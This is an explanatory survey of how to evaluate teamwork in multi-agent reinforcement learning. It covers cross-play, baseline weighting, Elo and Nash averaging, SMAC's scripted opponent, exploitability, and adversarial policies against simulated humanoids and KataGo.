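Self-play gives an agent little incentive to learn to adapt to new teammates if its training teammates always follow the same convention. Its policy may also stay fixed after training, although a network with memory can still change its behaviour during a match. When judging whether teamwork is flexible, whether the team recovers after a change of teammates matters more than whether its score drops at first.

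Researchers can check whether a team adapts to a newcomer by recording its score over time instead of reporting only an average. Suppose two teams both average 0.5 over ten rounds with a newcomer. One fails for five rounds and then succeeds in every round, while the other succeeds about half the time throughout. Only the first team seems to have worked out what the newcomer does. To make sure the newcomer didn't do all the adapting, the researchers should keep its policy fixed and give it no memory of earlier rounds.

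### Why a hostile teammate is a poor test

We learn very little by training a teammate to make the team lose, even if this finds the worst possible teammate, because any team fails with a saboteur. Training an opponent to win is a reasonable test, since opponents are supposed to make things difficult.

The court with two sides shows the problem. One player always goes left, and another looks where its partner is going and takes the free side. We can pair each with three different partners:

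| Player | Partner always goes left | Partner always goes right | Partner follows the player to the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the free side | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the saboteur in the last column, both players have a worst score of 0, so the test cannot distinguish them. Without the saboteur, the flexible player's worst score rises to 1, while the inflexible player's stays at 0.

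A fair test therefore needs a rule for excluding saboteurs. One such rule would require a partner to do well with a copy of itself. Sriraman and colleagues describe several training methods for finding policies that meet this requirement but are incompatible with other policies. A saboteur that ruins every game would fail the requirement, but so would the partner that always goes left, because two copies of it would go to the same side. The requirement is too strict for games in which teammates need different roles, unless the policy can tell which role it has.

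Lauffer and colleagues proposed a different restriction in 2025 with a method called rational policy gradient. The tester still searches for partners that expose a weakness, but each partner's policy must be the best response to at least one possible teammate. The restriction allows a partner that always goes left, because that is the best response to a player that always goes right. Following the other player to the same side never earns anything, so the restriction rules it out.

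In principle, a saboteur could still go undetected by cooperating only with teammates that give a secret signal. It could play as well as any other policy with those teammates while doing any amount of damage with the rest. Researchers should therefore also look at how a partner made the team fail. A failure is evidence of a convention if the newcomer went left because it expected its teammate to go right, but not if it checked for a signal, found none and then got in the way.

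## What can results against fixed baselines show?

Cross-play keeps the opponents the same and changes a teammate. More commonly, researchers keep the team together and report how often it beats a few fixed baselines. These results are easy to collect and compare, but they depend heavily on the choice of opponents.

### The average win rate

Suppose a team with policy π plays against n baselines and beats baseline $b_k$ with probability $p(\pi, b_k)$. Its average win rate is a weighted sum:

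$$W(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, p(\pi, b_k), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k = 1$$

Researchers usually give every baseline the same weight, 1/n. The 82.9% from the drone volleyball study is an average of this kind over five opponents. Equal weights may look neutral, but they still decide how much each kind of opponent counts. Take two invented teams:

| Opponent | Team X wins | Team Y wins |
|---|---|---|
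| Beginner | 95% | 80% |
| Scripted team | 90% | 70% |
| Strong team | 30% | 60% |
| Average, equal weights | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Average, half the weight on the strong team | 61.3% | 67.5% |

X ranks first with equal weights, but Y ranks first if the strong team counts for half. Adding a second strong team with the same results would also put Y first, so researchers can reverse a ranking through their choice of opponents without discussing weights. No choice of weights can reverse the ranking if one team does better against every opponent, which is a good reason to publish the separate results along with the average.

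### Elo ratings

The Elo ratings used in population-based training also summarise many results in one number. Each match corrects the ratings of the two players:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K(s - \hat{s})$$

Here s is the actual result for player i (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), ŝ is the expected result given the two ratings, and K scales the correction. With K = 32, a common value in chess, beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points.

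Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) showed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings stop changing, on average, when each player's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. The predictions for individual opponents can still be badly wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, all three players end up with the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

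Adding a second scissors player makes the ratings more misleading. If everyone plays everyone equally often, rock wins two of its three matches, paper wins one, and each scissors player scores 1.5, counting the draw between them as half a win. The ratings settle with rock about 92 points above scissors and paper about 92 points below. Elo then predicts that rock beats paper 74% of the time, even though rock has not improved and still loses every match against paper.

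Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies of a weak opponent can also distort population-based training, where ratings decide which agents to copy.

They also found a cycle among real programs. One version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat another version in 70% of games. The second version always beat Zen, a rival program, but Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. An extended rating that adds two numbers per player to represent cycles predicted all three winners correctly.

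### A cycle among soccer teams

Liu and colleagues found a similar cycle in 2019, when they needed opponents to evaluate their simulated soccer players. They had no human players or hand-written teams to use as a standard, so they took ten teams from earlier training runs with different methods and had them play a million matches. Three of the teams formed a cycle:

- Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B.
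- Team B won or drew 71.1% against C.
- Team C won or drew 65.3% against A.

Draws count in favor of both sides, so these percentages alone do not prove that each team won more often than it lost. But the researchers also computed an equilibrium over the ten teams, and all three received some weight. That could not have happened if one of them had been better than both of the others.

The Elo ranking was different, with B first at 1084 points, C second at 1069 and A only fifth at 1016. Liu and colleagues calculate from these ratings that B should beat A 62% of the time, though the standard formula gives about 60%. But A won more of their matches than B did.

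The choice of opponents also affected the ranking of the study's own agents. The best team from each of five populations played in an internal tournament of 50,000 matches. The team with the highest Elo rating had a memory and learned a separate value for each kind of reward. But against the three outside teams, a similar agent without separate values ended up doing better. Winning the internal tournament therefore showed only that a team was best against agents from the study's own populations.

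### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that the weights would come from the results themselves. It works as follows:

1. Play all agents against one another and record each win probability p.
2. Convert it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for an even match and about 4.6 for a 99% chance of winning.
3. As in policy-space response oracles, treat the choice of an agent as a single move in a game, here with the log-odds as the payoff, and compute the equilibrium mixture. If there are several, take the one that spreads the weight most evenly.
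4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against this mixture.

Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A just as often. Nash averaging gives each agent a weight of one third and a rating of zero. If an exact copy of C is added, a plain average of the log-odds gives A a score of −1.15 and B a score of +1.15, as if B were the better agent. Nash averaging splits C's weight between the two copies, so every rating stays at zero.

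The method therefore corrects for duplicates, including the extra scissors player. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and wins against weak agents no longer help anyone's rating. Liu and colleagues used the three soccer teams with non-zero weight as their standard evaluators. They scored every new agent by its expected goal difference against these teams, averaged with the equilibrium weights.

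But Nash averaging can only weigh the agents in the set. If the set contains rock and several copies of scissors, rock gets all the weight and looks unbeatable. Adding a single paper player removes rock's advantage. Similarly, a style of play that none of the ten soccer teams used could not affect their ratings, however effective it was. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit as "garbage in, garbage out".

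Its weights can also change abruptly. In one of their examples, three agents form a cycle, and the first gradually gets stronger. All three ratings stay at zero until the first agent stops losing to the third. The first agent then gets all the weight, and the second agent's rating drops from 0 to −1.5, although the results have hardly changed.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and that users cannot give more weight to the tasks they care about. For example, seven of the ten soccer teams received no weight, so a new agent could lose badly to any of them without affecting its score. This is acceptable if the goal is to find the strongest team, but not if the agent might face any of those seven in practice.

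Nash averaging was also designed for contests between two sides. In some later extensions to games with more players or mixed interests, adding copies could change the ratings, a problem that *Deviation Ratings* (2025) was meant to fix. Elo remains widely used, including for ranking chatbots, according to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026).

### StarCraft and its scripted opponent

Researchers relied on one baseline for years in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC. SMAC uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, describes the enemy as following hand-written rules from the game's built-in AI. An algorithm's score is the share of battles its team wins, and running out of time counts as a loss.

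Learning algorithms eventually won nearly every battle on most maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much the agents needed to see to do this by training policies that received only the time step and the agent's own number during battles. Such an agent cannot see its teammates or enemies, so it can only learn what to do at each time step.

On several of the 14 maps, these blind agents did as well as agents with normal observations. On others they did worse but still won often. They failed to learn a good policy on just four maps, including one where six units have to block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

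Agents that win without seeing each other cannot be responding to each other, even if their attacks look well coordinated. Training has given them action sequences that fit together. Agents with normal observations may still pay attention to their teammates, but their win rate on the same maps is not evidence that they do.

Ellis and colleagues therefore designed SMACv2, which randomises the types of units and their starting positions in every battle. Memorised sequences no longer work, and agents have to use information about both allies and enemies. But the opponent is still the built-in AI, so SMACv2 tests a team's ability to cope with new situations more than its ability to cope with new strategies.

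That opponent may also be much simpler than the "very difficult" AI that SMAC supposedly uses. *SMAClite* (2023) tested this on three maps by changing the difficulty setting while agents acted at random, with the same random seed each time. The enemy behaved identically at every level, and the agents' rewards agreed to at least ten decimal places. The study concludes that the built-in AI probably gives no orders. Each enemy unit appears to follow a single instruction in the map file to advance to a certain point and attack whatever it meets on the way.

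### Varying the opponents

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended the benchmark to opponents with different strategies. According to *MARPO* (2025), it mixes several scripted opponents, switches between strategies at random and allows self-play. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) cites SMAC-Hard for the finding that policies trained under a narrow range of conditions often collapse when conditions change.

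Their own experiments used SMAX, a faster version of SMAC in which researchers can easily change the enemy's policy. Teams trained with the standard algorithms MAPPO and QMIX against only the default opponent won almost every battle against it, but their win rates collapsed against modified strategies.

Training against several opponents did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues combined 63 enemy strategies with different starting distances between the two sides, which gave 189 configurations. They trained teams on some of these and kept others out for testing. The table shows the average results for MAPPO on five maps, with eight training runs per map:

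| Configurations in training | Configurations held out | Win rate in training configurations | Win rate in held-out configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 53.7% | 19.7% |
| 30 | 10 | 53.5% | 17.2% |
| Average of the three | | 61.0% | 34.5% |

The teammates stayed the same throughout, so unfamiliar partners cannot explain the drop. But the starting distance also varied, so the enemy's strategy may not explain all of it. The table also does not show that training against more opponents makes a team less adaptable, because each row uses a different held-out set and some sets may be harder.

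Kim and colleagues designed a method that rewards agents for actions that influence what the enemy does next. It raised the average win rate to 78.2% in the training configurations and 59.5% in the held-out ones. Their agents did much better against new opponents, but even they lost much of their advantage.

Other recent work also replaces the single script. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses learning algorithms to create more varied opponents for an extended version of SMAC-Hard. *Starcraft+* introduces an arena where teams trained by different algorithms play each other. The arena makes the opposition less predictable, but it brings back the problem of cycles, since a team's score now depends on which other algorithms take part. The original SMAC benchmark is still in use, and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement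 Learning* (2026) calls it a standard testbed.

### Three ways a baseline misleads

A baseline can give a false impression of a team if the baseline is weak, if the team trained against it, or if researchers used it to choose which version of the team to report.

Results against a weak baseline cannot show which of two good teams is better. Both may win 99% of their matches against an enemy that only walks forward and attacks, even if one is far better than the other against a competent team.

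If the team trained against the baseline, it may have learned that opponent's particular weaknesses, as the collapse in SMAX illustrates. The same problem can arise when the baseline is closely related to a training opponent. For example, an earlier version of the team or another member of its population probably shares many of the habits that the team learned to beat. Researchers should therefore report where each baseline came from and whether the team ever played against it or related agents.

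The last problem can arise even if the team never trained against the baseline. During training, researchers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, and may later report the one with the best results. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and each plays 100 test matches. Chance alone will give their measured win rates a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will have a measured win rate of about 59% on average.

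Playing new matches with the chosen checkpoint removes this element of luck. But a checkpoint that won because it happened to suit that baseline will win the new matches too, so researchers also need to test it against an opponent that was not used to choose it. Kim and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every 500,000 steps, or 20 over 10 million steps of training, but they scored each run by its final win rate instead of picking the best checkpoint.

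### Did teamwork win the match?

Even a win against a strong, unfamiliar opponent does not show that teamwork caused it. In their 2021 study of humanoid football, Liu and colleagues found that better performance went together with better movement skills and better coordination. A team may win because its players run faster, stay on their feet and kick accurately, whether or not they coordinate.

One control is to replace a teammate with a simple scripted player that can do the basic job, such as going to the ball and kicking it towards the goal, but ignores its teammates. The rest of the team and the opponents stay the same.

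Suppose the original team wins 80% of its matches and the team with the scripted player wins 77%. If the script is no more skilful than the player it replaced, that player's cooperation added at most about 3 percentage points to the win rate against this opponent. The team may still cooperate, but it wins mainly for other reasons.

A large drop is harder to interpret. If the win rate falls from 80% to 40%, the script may be a poor player, fail to respond to its teammates, or follow a different convention and get in their way.

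Researchers can separate skill from responsiveness by comparing two scripts that move and kick equally well. One reacts only to the ball, while the other also moves into the space its teammate leaves open. If the team wins 45% of its matches with the first and 65% with the second, responding to a teammate raises the win rate by 20 percentage points in this game. Researchers would still have to test directly whether the original player responds this way, for example by moving its teammate and observing whether its actions change.

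### What fixed baselines do show

Results against a fixed baseline can still show that a team is competent. A team that regularly beats an opponent that can serve, pass and attack must have learned to play volleyball to some standard. Even an opponent that acts at random is useful early in training. Liu and colleagues included one in 2019 to show early progress, but gave it no weight in the final scores.

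Baselines also provide a common scale. In self-play, a team's win rate against its current copy stays near 50% no matter how much the team improves, because the copy improves too. A rise from 20% to 70% against a fixed opponent shows that the team has become better at beating that opponent. Research groups can also compare their methods if they use the same baselines under the same rules.

A loss to a fixed baseline is often more informative than a win. If a baseline reliably beats a team, the team has a definite weakness, and researchers can study the matches to find it. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the team is also exploitable, because no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average.

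Agents that beat a fixed baseline may still have weaknesses, because the baseline exposes a weakness only if its usual style of play happens to exploit it. In capture the flag, professional testers beat the agents by adapting to their habits, which a fixed baseline cannot do.

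## Does the teamwork survive an opponent trained to beat it?

An opponent trained against one particular team searches directly for that team's weaknesses, unlike a fixed baseline. Game theorists use "exploitability" to mean how much the best such opponent could lower the team's score.

### Exploitability

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the measure for games between two sides with strictly opposed interests. Every such game has a value v\*, the best average result that a side can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. Let v(π, σ) be the average result of policy π against an opponent σ. The measure is how far the result of π against its best response falls short of v\*:

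$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma)$$

When the two sides have different tasks, Timbers and colleagues average the shortfall over both. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. In a symmetric game, v\* is a 50% chance of winning, so a team that wins 20% of its matches against its best response has an exploitability of 30 percentage points.

The definition also covers teams if teammates share one reward and each team counts as one player. The opponent σ is then a whole team, and taking the minimum means assuming that its members coordinate perfectly.

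### A surprise shot and two defences

A small invented volleyball game shows what the measure adds to a win rate. The attacking team chooses between a full attack and a short surprise shot, while the defenders stand either deep or forward. The table gives the attacking team's chance of winning the rally:

| Attack | Deep defence | Forward defence |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Short shot | 0.8 | 0.2 |

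Suppose the team trains against a frozen opponent that always defends deep. The team will learn to play the short shot every time and win 80% of rallies. If the opponent then learns to stand forward, the same policy wins only 20%.

To find the equilibrium, let p be the share of short shots. The team wins 0.5 + 0.3p of its rallies against a deep defence and 0.7 − 0.5p against a forward one. These are equal when p is 0.25, which gives the team a 57.5% win rate against either defence. Any other p lowers the win rate against one of the defences, so the value of the game is 0.575.

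| Share of short shots | Wins against frozen deep defence | Guaranteed wins | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| A quarter | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0 |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.375 |

Learning the short shot raised the team's win rate against the frozen defender from 0.5 to 0.8. Only 0.075 of this 0.3 gain remains when the defenders adapt, because a team with both shots can guarantee 0.575 and a team with only the full attack can guarantee 0.5. The other 0.225 comes from exploiting an opponent that never comes forward. This equals that opponent's exploitability, since a perfect defence would have held the attacking team to 0.575.

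The short shot is therefore useful, but less so than the win rate suggests. A team that drops it can be exploited too, because the defenders can then stay deep.

As in rock-paper-scissors, playing safe means winning less against opponents that could be exploited. The equilibrium team wins only 57.5% of the time against the frozen defender. Timbers and colleagues saw the same effect in Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, where a near-equilibrium strategy took only 30% of the possible winnings from a badly flawed opponent.

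Mixing the two attacks unpredictably also takes teamwork. If a setter and an attacker each decide independently to prepare the short shot a quarter of the time, they agree in only 62.5% of rallies (0.25² + 0.75²). They need a common signal, as the drivers at the crossing did, but one that the defenders cannot read. A centralised controller can draw one random number for the whole team, but separate players need a cue that only they share.

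### Training an exploiter

Computing an exact best response means going through every possible situation in the game, which is hopeless in chess, let alone in a physical simulation. Researchers train an approximate one instead, often called an exploiter or adversary:

1. Freeze the policy of the team under test.
2. Train a new opponent against it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning.
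3. Play fresh matches between the two.
4. Subtract the exploiter's expected result at equilibrium from its actual result.

Freezing the team makes the exploiter's task easier than ordinary self-play. The team's policy no longer changes, so the exploiter faces a single-agent learning problem in a stable environment.

Training an exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the exploiter can't do better than the best response and may do much worse. In the volleyball game, an exploiter that has learned to stand forward only 70% of the time loses 38% of rallies to a team that always plays short. This gives a measured exploitability of 0.195, about half the true value of 0.375.

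The bound is tighter in some games than in others. Timbers and colleagues compared trained exploiters with exact best responses in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where neural-network exploiters reached between 86% and 97% of the true figure. In a larger poker game, however, an exploiter won only 69% of the maximum possible against a policy that calls every bet.

Their chess experiment shows how the method can fail completely. The exploiter learned to beat an agent saved early in training, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more training updates. The researchers blame a lack of feedback, because an exploiter that never wins has nothing to learn from. But the finished agent could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a widely used chess program, so it presumably had weaknesses that the exploiter missed.

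The problem is worse for teams because the exploiter has to be a team too. The exploiter may lose because the team under test is hard to exploit, or because its own members never learned to cooperate. One precaution is to train several exploiters from different random seeds and report the most successful. Another is to have a centralised controller run the exploiting team, so its members don't need to form a convention.

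### A drone volleyball benchmark on which the measures disagree

In *VolleyBots*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured win rates, Elo ratings and approximate exploitability for the same simulated drones. They compared four training methods: self-play against the current policy, fictitious self-play against a pool of past policies, and two versions of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), one with equal weights on earlier policies and one with equilibrium weights. The win rates below are averages against the policies from the other methods. Exploitability is in percentage points above an even chance of winning.

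| Training method | Exploitability, one-a-side | Win rate, one-a-side | Exploitability, three-a-side | Win rate, three-a-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 48.6 | 0.55 | 25.8 | 0.59 |
| Fictitious self-play | 30.4 | 0.63 | 38.9 | 0.52 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 18.5 | 0.35 | 49.5 | 0.28 |
| PSRO, equilibrium weights | 10.7 | 0.47 | 35.8 | 0.61 |

In one-a-side play, fictitious self-play has the best win rate, but an exploiter trained against it wins about 80% of the time. PSRO with equilibrium weights wins slightly less than half of its matches against the other methods, and its exploiter wins only about 61% of the time. Which method is better depends on whether opponents can train against it.

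The Elo ratings also conflict with the average win rates. PSRO with equilibrium weights is first, at 1147, and fictitious self-play is only third, at 927. When every policy plays every other equally often, settled Elo ratings should rank them in the same order as their average win rates. The mismatch probably arises because each game changes the ratings so much. Xu and colleagues set K to 168, so a win between equally rated policies moves each rating by 84 points, and the last few games can change the order.

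The three-a-side figures bear more directly on teamwork but are harder to compare. Plain self-play appears to be the least exploitable, but Xu and colleagues tested it differently from the rest. They split its matches into serves and rallies, training a dedicated exploiter for the rallies but using an existing fictitious self-play policy for the serves without further training. An exploiter that isn't trained on serves probably finds fewer weaknesses, so self-play's figure of 25.8 may be too low.

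These teams also had little teamwork to exploit. Xu and colleagues report that the teams learned to serve but did not develop more advanced team strategies. In six-a-side play, none of the methods learned to serve the ball into the opponents' court.

A team with a hand-written strategy won 69.5% of 1,000 matches against the self-play team, although self-play was the equilibrium choice among the four learned methods. Its drones learned separate skills such as passing and attacking, and fixed rules decided which drone used which skill. The back drone always passed to the front left drone, which set the ball for the front right drone, which hit it left or right with equal probability. An equilibrium within a set of policies does not guarantee protection against a policy outside that set, a limit that also applies to Nash averaging.

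But the 69.5% result was again achieved against a frozen opponent. An exploiter could learn that the ball always travels from the back to the front left to the front right and position its defenders accordingly, since only the direction of the final shot is random. The drones in this team never switch roles, so its success also shows that a fixed division of labour was enough to beat the learned teams at their level of skill.

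### Winning by lying down

Training an opponent to find hidden weaknesses became prominent in 2019, when *Adversarial Policies*, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, used this method against simulated humanoid robots. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play against past versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long.

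In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker from the original training won 47% of the time, while the exploiter won 86% of the time. The exploiter never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the exploiter's position from the runner by replacing it with a typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the exploiter, although this change made it worse against the ordinary blocker. The exploiter was therefore winning through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. A blocker that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone did not explain the runner's falls.

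Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the exploiter, which cut the exploiter's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new exploiter trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the original had. The new exploiter had to use a different method, tripping the runner with its body, so retraining had removed one weakness but left another.

### KataGo and the circular trap

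The humanoids were not especially good at their games, so a stronger agent might have been harder to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their exploiters trained against a frozen KataGo and could query its network to predict its moves, an advantage an ordinary opponent would not have.

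The first exploiter needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training computation to win 99.9% of games against the network playing without looking ahead (search). It tricked KataGo into ending the game too early under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, the exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another exploiter against the corrected program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. Training the exploiter took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The exploiter won 97.3% of games even when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps before each move, enough to make it much stronger than any human.

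This exploiter had learned very little about Go in general. It beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs could beat it, so the results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trap from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online.

KataGo remained a very good Go player despite this, and a team that loses to an exploiter may similarly coordinate well apart from one flaw.

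KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. The old exploiter then won almost no games. After about 50% more training, an updated exploiter won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 search steps, still using a variant of the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough defences:

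- **More practice positions:** By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained on hand-made trap positions for about a year. A new exploiter found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo used moderate search.
- **Repeated attack and defence:** The researchers alternated between training an exploiter and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier exploiters most of the time but lost 81% of games to a new one, again with moderate search.
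- **A different network:** They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. The new program lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the ring attack.

Changing the network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. An agent that meets only opponents with its own strengths and way of reasoning may never need to learn what an opponent that reasons differently would exploit.

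*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining an agent against its own exploiters made it substantially more resistant to exploiters produced by other algorithms as well. The Go results nevertheless suggest that the hardest test is a new exploiter trained after the defence is in place.

### Exploiters inside the training loop

If exploiters find weaknesses that self-play misses, they can also take part in training. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that reached grandmaster level in 2019. Its training population, called a league, contained three kinds of agent:

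- **Main agents** trained against the whole league, including their own past versions, and supplied the final player.
- **Main exploiters** trained only to beat the current main agents.
- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses that the league as a whole had in common.

Frozen copies of all three joined the league, so the main agents kept meeting the strategies that had beaten them. The exploiters did not have to play well against any other opponents, and their training restarted periodically so that they would look for new weaknesses.

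In the volleyball game, an exploiter would soon learn to defend forward against a team that always plays short. Adding this defender to the training population removes the incentive to play short every time, but what the team learns instead depends on how often it faces each type of defender. If half of the opponents stand forward, the full attack wins 60% of rallies and the short shot only 50%, so the team learns to stop using the short shot. The two attacks win equally often only when five in eight opponents defend deep. Training therefore has to keep adjusting the mix of opponents, or the team may swing from one exploitable extreme to the other.

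AlphaStar does not show how well its training method works for teammates, because a single policy controlled each army. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) uses a related method for teams of four-legged robots. Attackers and defenders take turns training against a growing population of earlier opponents, starting with defenders that move at random or chase the ball. When one side's score passes a threshold, its current policy is added to the population and the other side starts training. This gives each side more varied practice, but no agent is trained solely to beat the current team.

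Recent evidence suggests that league training and PSRO reduce exploitability without removing it. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) compared both methods with ordinary single-player training in the one-on-one game Street Fighter. Their policies were generally harder to exploit, but a trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one of them, and none was close to an equilibrium.

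*Learning to Contest* (2026) obtained larger gains in a group of six agents, where the exploiter was a member trying to take more than its share. On a scale where 1 means a fair outcome and 6 means the group has no protection, training against a fixed greedy agent gave scores between 1.90 and 2.24. Training against a growing pool of learned exploiters lowered the scores to between 1.20 and 1.51.

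Those scores are lower bounds, since another exploiter might do better. In the study, when competition was most wasteful, a simple agent that always claimed the resource took more than the trained exploiter, which backed off when the group resisted. Researchers should therefore try simple scripted exploiters as well as learned ones.

### If every policy can be beaten

A defender of self-play might object that exploitability is too strict a test of teamwork. Practical policies for complex games are unlikely to be exact equilibria, so an opponent with enough training will always find a weakness. If having such a weakness meant that a team's cooperation was a trick, every learned team would fail the test, and so would human teams.

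The objection is correct about a simple pass or fail. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They propose looking at how hard the exploiter has to work. The table makes this comparison for the humanoid runner and KataGo:

| Policy under attack | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's training, relative to the policy's |
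|---|---|---|
| Humanoid runner | 86% | Under 3% |
| KataGo without search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| KataGo with passing rule, no search | 100% | 14% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence, 512 search steps | 81% | Under 5% |
| The same program, 65,536 search steps | 42% | 26% |

Blocking the passing trick increased the computation needed to beat KataGo about a hundredfold. After the nine rounds of defence, the exploiter trained with less computation won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, so the defence did help when KataGo could search that much. The percentages are a rough guide, since the programs had received different amounts of training and some exploiters started from earlier exploiters.

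Exploiters can also gain less as the policy they are trained against improves. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against saved versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player game, the exploiter earned about 1.0 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions.

A team that is hard to exploit is robust, but that could be because each drone flies well. To learn about its teamwork, researchers need to retrain the team against the exploiter and see which behaviour remains. The retraining should include older opponents, because a team retrained against the exploiter alone could lose useful team behaviour. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a runner against only its exploiter, it lost its ability to play against ordinary blockers.

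Suppose a volleyball team plays the short shot in every rally at first, with the setter and attacker switching roles to disguise it, but in only about a quarter of rallies after several rounds of retraining. This suggests that the shot is a sound tactic the team had overused against a weak opponent, because a shot that worked only because of the opponent's flaw should disappear. If the players also keep switching roles in the other three quarters of rallies, the switching must have some use besides disguising the short shot.

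A behaviour may also persist without helping the team if no exploiter punishes it. Researchers can check this by fixing each drone's role and training a new exploiter against the restricted team, using the same budget as before. If the restricted team is easier to beat, role switching helps the unrestricted team against opponents that adapt. Researchers should then repeat the teammate tests, for example by moving one drone and recording how the others respond, because a routine that ignores teammates could also be hard to exploit.

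## What happens when teammates have interests of their own?

Teammates who share one reward cannot gain at each other's expense. If each has its own reward, a team can beat every opponent while one member does most of the unpleasant work and receives a small share of the team's total return. This is exploitation in the strict sense, and the team's win rate does not reveal it.

### Taking turns at the good job

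Suppose two volleyball players each choose, before every rally, whether to attack or to set. The attacker earns 3 points and the setter earns 1. If both choose the same job, neither earns anything. The table gives one player's points:

| | Partner attacks | Partner sets |
|---|---|---|
| Player attacks | 0 | 3 |
| Player sets | 1 | 0 |

If the players take turns, each averages 2. If one always attacks and the other always sets, the attacker earns 3 and the setter earns 1. The total is 4 either way, so the team's results don't show which arrangement it uses. The setter can't do better alone, because if it starts attacking too, both get nothing.

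Whether the attacker exploits the setter depends on what we compare the setter's 1 point with. A fairness test compares it with an equal share of the total, 2 points, and the setter falls short. A security test compares it with the highest average the setter could guarantee itself whatever its partner does. A player that attacks with probability q averages 3q points against a partner that sets and 1 − q against one that attacks. The guarantee is highest when these are equal, at q = 1/4, which gives 0.75 points. The setter earns more than that, so by this test the fixed split is not exploitation.

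The security test sets a low standard, since even 0.8 points would pass. The fairness test can be too strict when players contribute unequally, because a much better attacker may deserve the job. In this game the players are equally good and taking turns doesn't hurt the team, so the setter can reasonably complain.

In the ball-chasing example, switching roles raised the team's chance of scoring. Here it leaves the total unchanged and shares the burden of setting, but not always equally. If the nearer player sets and 80% of balls land nearer to player A, then A averages 1.4 points and B averages 2.6, although both play both roles.

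People can learn to take turns in a similar game, with payoffs of 3 and 2. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone in which turn-taking was much more common when players could see each other moving towards a choice. Some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

### Who cleans the river?

Learned agents face a harder version of this problem in Clean Up, a game described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). The game is part of Melting Pot, a collection of more than 80 tests with unfamiliar co-players. Seven players each earn a point for every apple they pick, but apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Players have to leave the orchard to clean the river and earn nothing directly for doing so, so each does best in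 the short term by picking apples while others clean.

Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms in both a selfish version, which learned from the agent's own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the group's average reward. In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that moved at random.

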